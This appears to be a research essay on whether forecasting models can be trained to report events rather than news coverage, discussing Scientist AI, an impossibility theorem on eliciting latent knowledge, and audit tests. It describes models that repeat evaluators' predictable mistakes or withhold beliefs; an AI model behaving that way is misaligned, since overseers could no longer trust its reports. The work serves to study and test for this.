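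A model can fit news reports better by giving its hidden variable the wrong meaning. Suppose 300 of 1,000 months have a massacre, and word reaches the capital after 90 of them. In those 90 months, each of three national newspapers independently runs the story 90% of the time. In the other months, none of them does. Each newspaper then publishes 81 stories, and any two have about 73 in common. A model looking for a single hidden fact behind the stories would estimate that it was true in 81 × 81/73 ≈ 90 months. That fact is "word reached the capital", which fits the stories better than "there was a massacre" because the newspapers tend to either all report a massacre or all miss it. If the model labels its one variable "there was a massacre", it will put the monthly risk at 9% instead of 30%. A second variable could represent the 210 massacres that the newspapers never heard about, but those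 massacres left no stories to fit it to.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement gets its meaning from its connections to other statements. "25 people died in district D" has paraphrases and translations, implies that at least 20 people died, and contradicts the army's claim that nobody did. A variable with the wrong meaning might fit some of these related statements but generally not all of them. The same words also appear in the claim and in the variable's name, so one shared meaning is the simplest for the model to learn. A hidden second meaning would make the model more complex and would have to improve its predictions enough to justify that complexity.

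They add that facts usually come before claims in the causal chain. One fact can explain what many people say about it, in different places and languages. Facts also have to be consistent with each other, whereas two people can make contradictory claims. If the evidence doesn't settle what a variable means, the model should express uncertainty or decline to answer.

This is a good reply for subjects with many kinds of evidence. If a census finds 400 people missing from a village that no newspaper mentioned, "many people died" can explain the finding but "widely reported" can't. The reply is much weaker for district D, where the data may contain few such traces. In the example of the three newspapers, the wrong meaning is the simpler explanation of the stories. For elections, earthquakes and most other things that people write about, "it happened" and "it was widely reported" nearly always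 agree, so most of the training data would do little to correct the mistake.

Bengio and colleagues present these arguments as assumptions to test, not as proven results. When someone asked Bengio during his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* which part of the program might prove hard, he named this drift in meaning. He has arguments against it but can't completely rule it out. He suggested checking that the variables' meanings match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. That would catch a bizarre meaning, but an ordinary language model has learned from the same newspapers, so it could also confuse massacres with reported massacres.

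Even when statements have the right meaning, the model might not reveal everything it has worked out. Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly solves eliciting latent knowledge, because a network could hold beliefs that it never expresses in words. They expect that, given enough data and computing power, confident answers will almost always deserve confidence. For uncertain events, they apply this to statements about probabilities, such as "The posterior probability of x is between 0.25 and 0.35", which is definitely true or false. The model might still answer "unknown" when it could have said more. That is tolerable in a safety check, which can block any action whose safety is uncertain, but it is less useful to someone who has to decide this week where to send ambulances.

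### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that rewarding a model's answers can't guarantee honesty. They describe the world as a network of variables linked by cause and effect. An evaluator sees some of the variables and rewards the model when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. An answer is honest if the model considers it the most probable. A model is "robustly capable" on a set of conditions if it gives the best-scoring answers under all of them.

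They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can predict, every robustly capable model will repeat those mistakes instead of saying what it believes. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, training may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator. In this second case, the best answers during training are the same whether the model aims to say what is true or what the evaluator will conclude. A training method that does not distinguish between equally capable models can therefore produce either kind of model, and the two give different answers once the evaluator starts making mistakes.

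Their example is a model that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples perfectly but would miss subtle bugs that someone had hidden on purpose. Training on the engineer's labels doesn't determine whether the model will report those bugs or overlook them as the engineer would. District C corresponds to the training examples, and district D to the code with hidden bugs.

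The proofs simplify by assuming that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables and agree on what each question refers to, which rules out the drift in meaning that worries Bengio. They also assume that the model is never mistaken about what it observes. The result about predictable mistakes further assumes that the model's answers affect nothing except its reward.

The most important simplification for forecasting is that the model gives a single best guess instead of a probability. If the risk of a massacre in district D is 30%, the honest best guess is No, and a resolver that relies on the newspaper will usually answer No too, so by the paper's definition it makes no predictable mistake there. If the risk were 70%, the honest guess would be Yes, but only about 22% of the resolver's answers would be Yes, and the theorem would apply. The problem is worse for a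 forecaster scored on probabilities, because at either level of risk it scores better by forecasting reports instead of events. Even random errors, which leave the best guess unchanged, change the best probability.

The theorem proves only that training may produce a model that simulates the evaluator, not how likely that is. A developer could still try to remove the conditions under which her evaluator fails by auditing some months in every kind of district. She could also use a training method that favors honest models over equally capable dishonest ones.

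The two papers mainly disagree about whether the theorem applies to Scientist AI. Friedl and colleagues write that their results apply to non-agentic systems like it. Bengio and colleagues argue that the literal meaning of a statement gives the simplest explanation of the data, which implies that their training isn't indifferent. If they are right, the theorem's condition isn't met, so it doesn't rule out their approach. The theorem can't settle this because it doesn't address which models real training methods tend to produce. For subjects like district D, I doubt that simplicity favors the honest model strongly enough.

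The theorem covers only methods that judge a model by its behavior, so Friedl and colleagues hope for methods that use its internal workings. One attempt is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an August 2026 study by Fornasiere, Menon and others, which found that these oracles do significantly worse without a safe base model to build them from. That is discouraging, since an oracle built from a flawed model may inherit the flaw. But the study tested a worst case, and it leaves open whether an oracle built from an early version of a model can audit a later one. The developer could use a copy saved before she trained the model on reports.

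### Asking about the event and the report separately

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing a model with pairs of questions that differ in one respect, such as whether x is true and whether a particular source said x. Other pairs would reword or translate a statement, or check that the model doesn't accept both a statement and its opposite. They also propose asking plain factual questions on subjects where the training data consist mostly of claims, as in district D. They report no results from any of these tests. Fornasiere and colleagues write that work on the system is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

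*When Context Misleads* (2026) tests whether an ordinary language model, Qwen3-8B, can distinguish what is true from what is true according to the text. Its benchmark has 3,500 cases, each with a prompt that contains a misleading theory and a statement of where that theory applies. For each case, the benchmark separates the answer that is true in reality from the one that follows from the theory. The researchers also reworded the statements to check that their training method's improvement didn't come from memorized phrases. The task is easier than forecasting because the real answer is already known and the model may have learned it.

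*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that putting a statement in the prompt shifts a model's answers whether the statement is true or false, and that a false statement can even make the correct answer more likely. So a model that raises its forecast after reading that a newspaper reported a massacre may be reacting to the words rather than the evidence. The developer can check by changing only the source. With the rates given earlier, a newspaper report should raise the probability of x from 30% to 87%, and a claim by the militia's channel should raise it to only 46%. If the forecast rises equally in both cases, the model isn't adjusting for who made the claim.

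The basic test for a forecaster is to ask it in May, in separate conversations, whether fighting will kill 25 or more people in June and whether a newspaper will report that it did. The developer then compares the answers with audited records. She needs the records because a model could give different answers to the two questions without forecasting the event separately. For example, a model that has learned that newspapers miss things could simply double its forecast of a report whenever someone asks about the event.

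| What the model does | District C: event, report | District D: event, report | Added Brier score on events: C | Added Brier score on events: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts each correctly | 0.30, 0.284 | 0.30, 0.104 | 0 | 0 |
| Always forecasts the report | 0.284, 0.284 | 0.104, 0.104 | 0.0003 | 0.038 |
| Doubles the report forecast | 0.57, 0.284 | 0.21, 0.104 | 0.072 | 0.008 |

The model that doubles its forecasts gives clearly different answers to the two questions in both districts, but its event forecasts are wrong in both. By the formula above, detecting these errors takes about 400 audited months in district D and about 50 in district C. Detecting the model that always forecasts the report takes about 90 audited months in district D and is practically impossible in district C. The audit should therefore cover both kinds of district, and the developer should keep the audit results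 out of training.

She can also test the model without an audit by changing only the news coverage described in the prompt. For example, she can add that the regional newspaper's owner has retired and closed it, cutting the reporting rate in district D from 0.3 to 0.1. The forecast of a report should fall from 0.104 to about 0.04, while the forecast of the event should hardly move. If both fall, the model is treating a drop in coverage as a drop in violence. The reason for the closure matters, because a newspaper closing after threats from a militia is evidence of danger. Passing this test shows that the model doesn't confuse the two questions in this particular way, but not that its original event forecast of 0.30 was right.

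A developer could run a first trial on records from the war in Afghanistan, using ACLED's entries for 2008 and 2009 as the reports and the military's log as a rough substitute for an audit. The developer would ask a model both what was reported and what happened in the same districts and weeks. Current models may well have read about the war, and the log misses some clashes, so the accuracy of the forecasts would be weak evidence of skill. The trial could still show whether a model's two answers differ more in remote districts, where the log and the news differ most.
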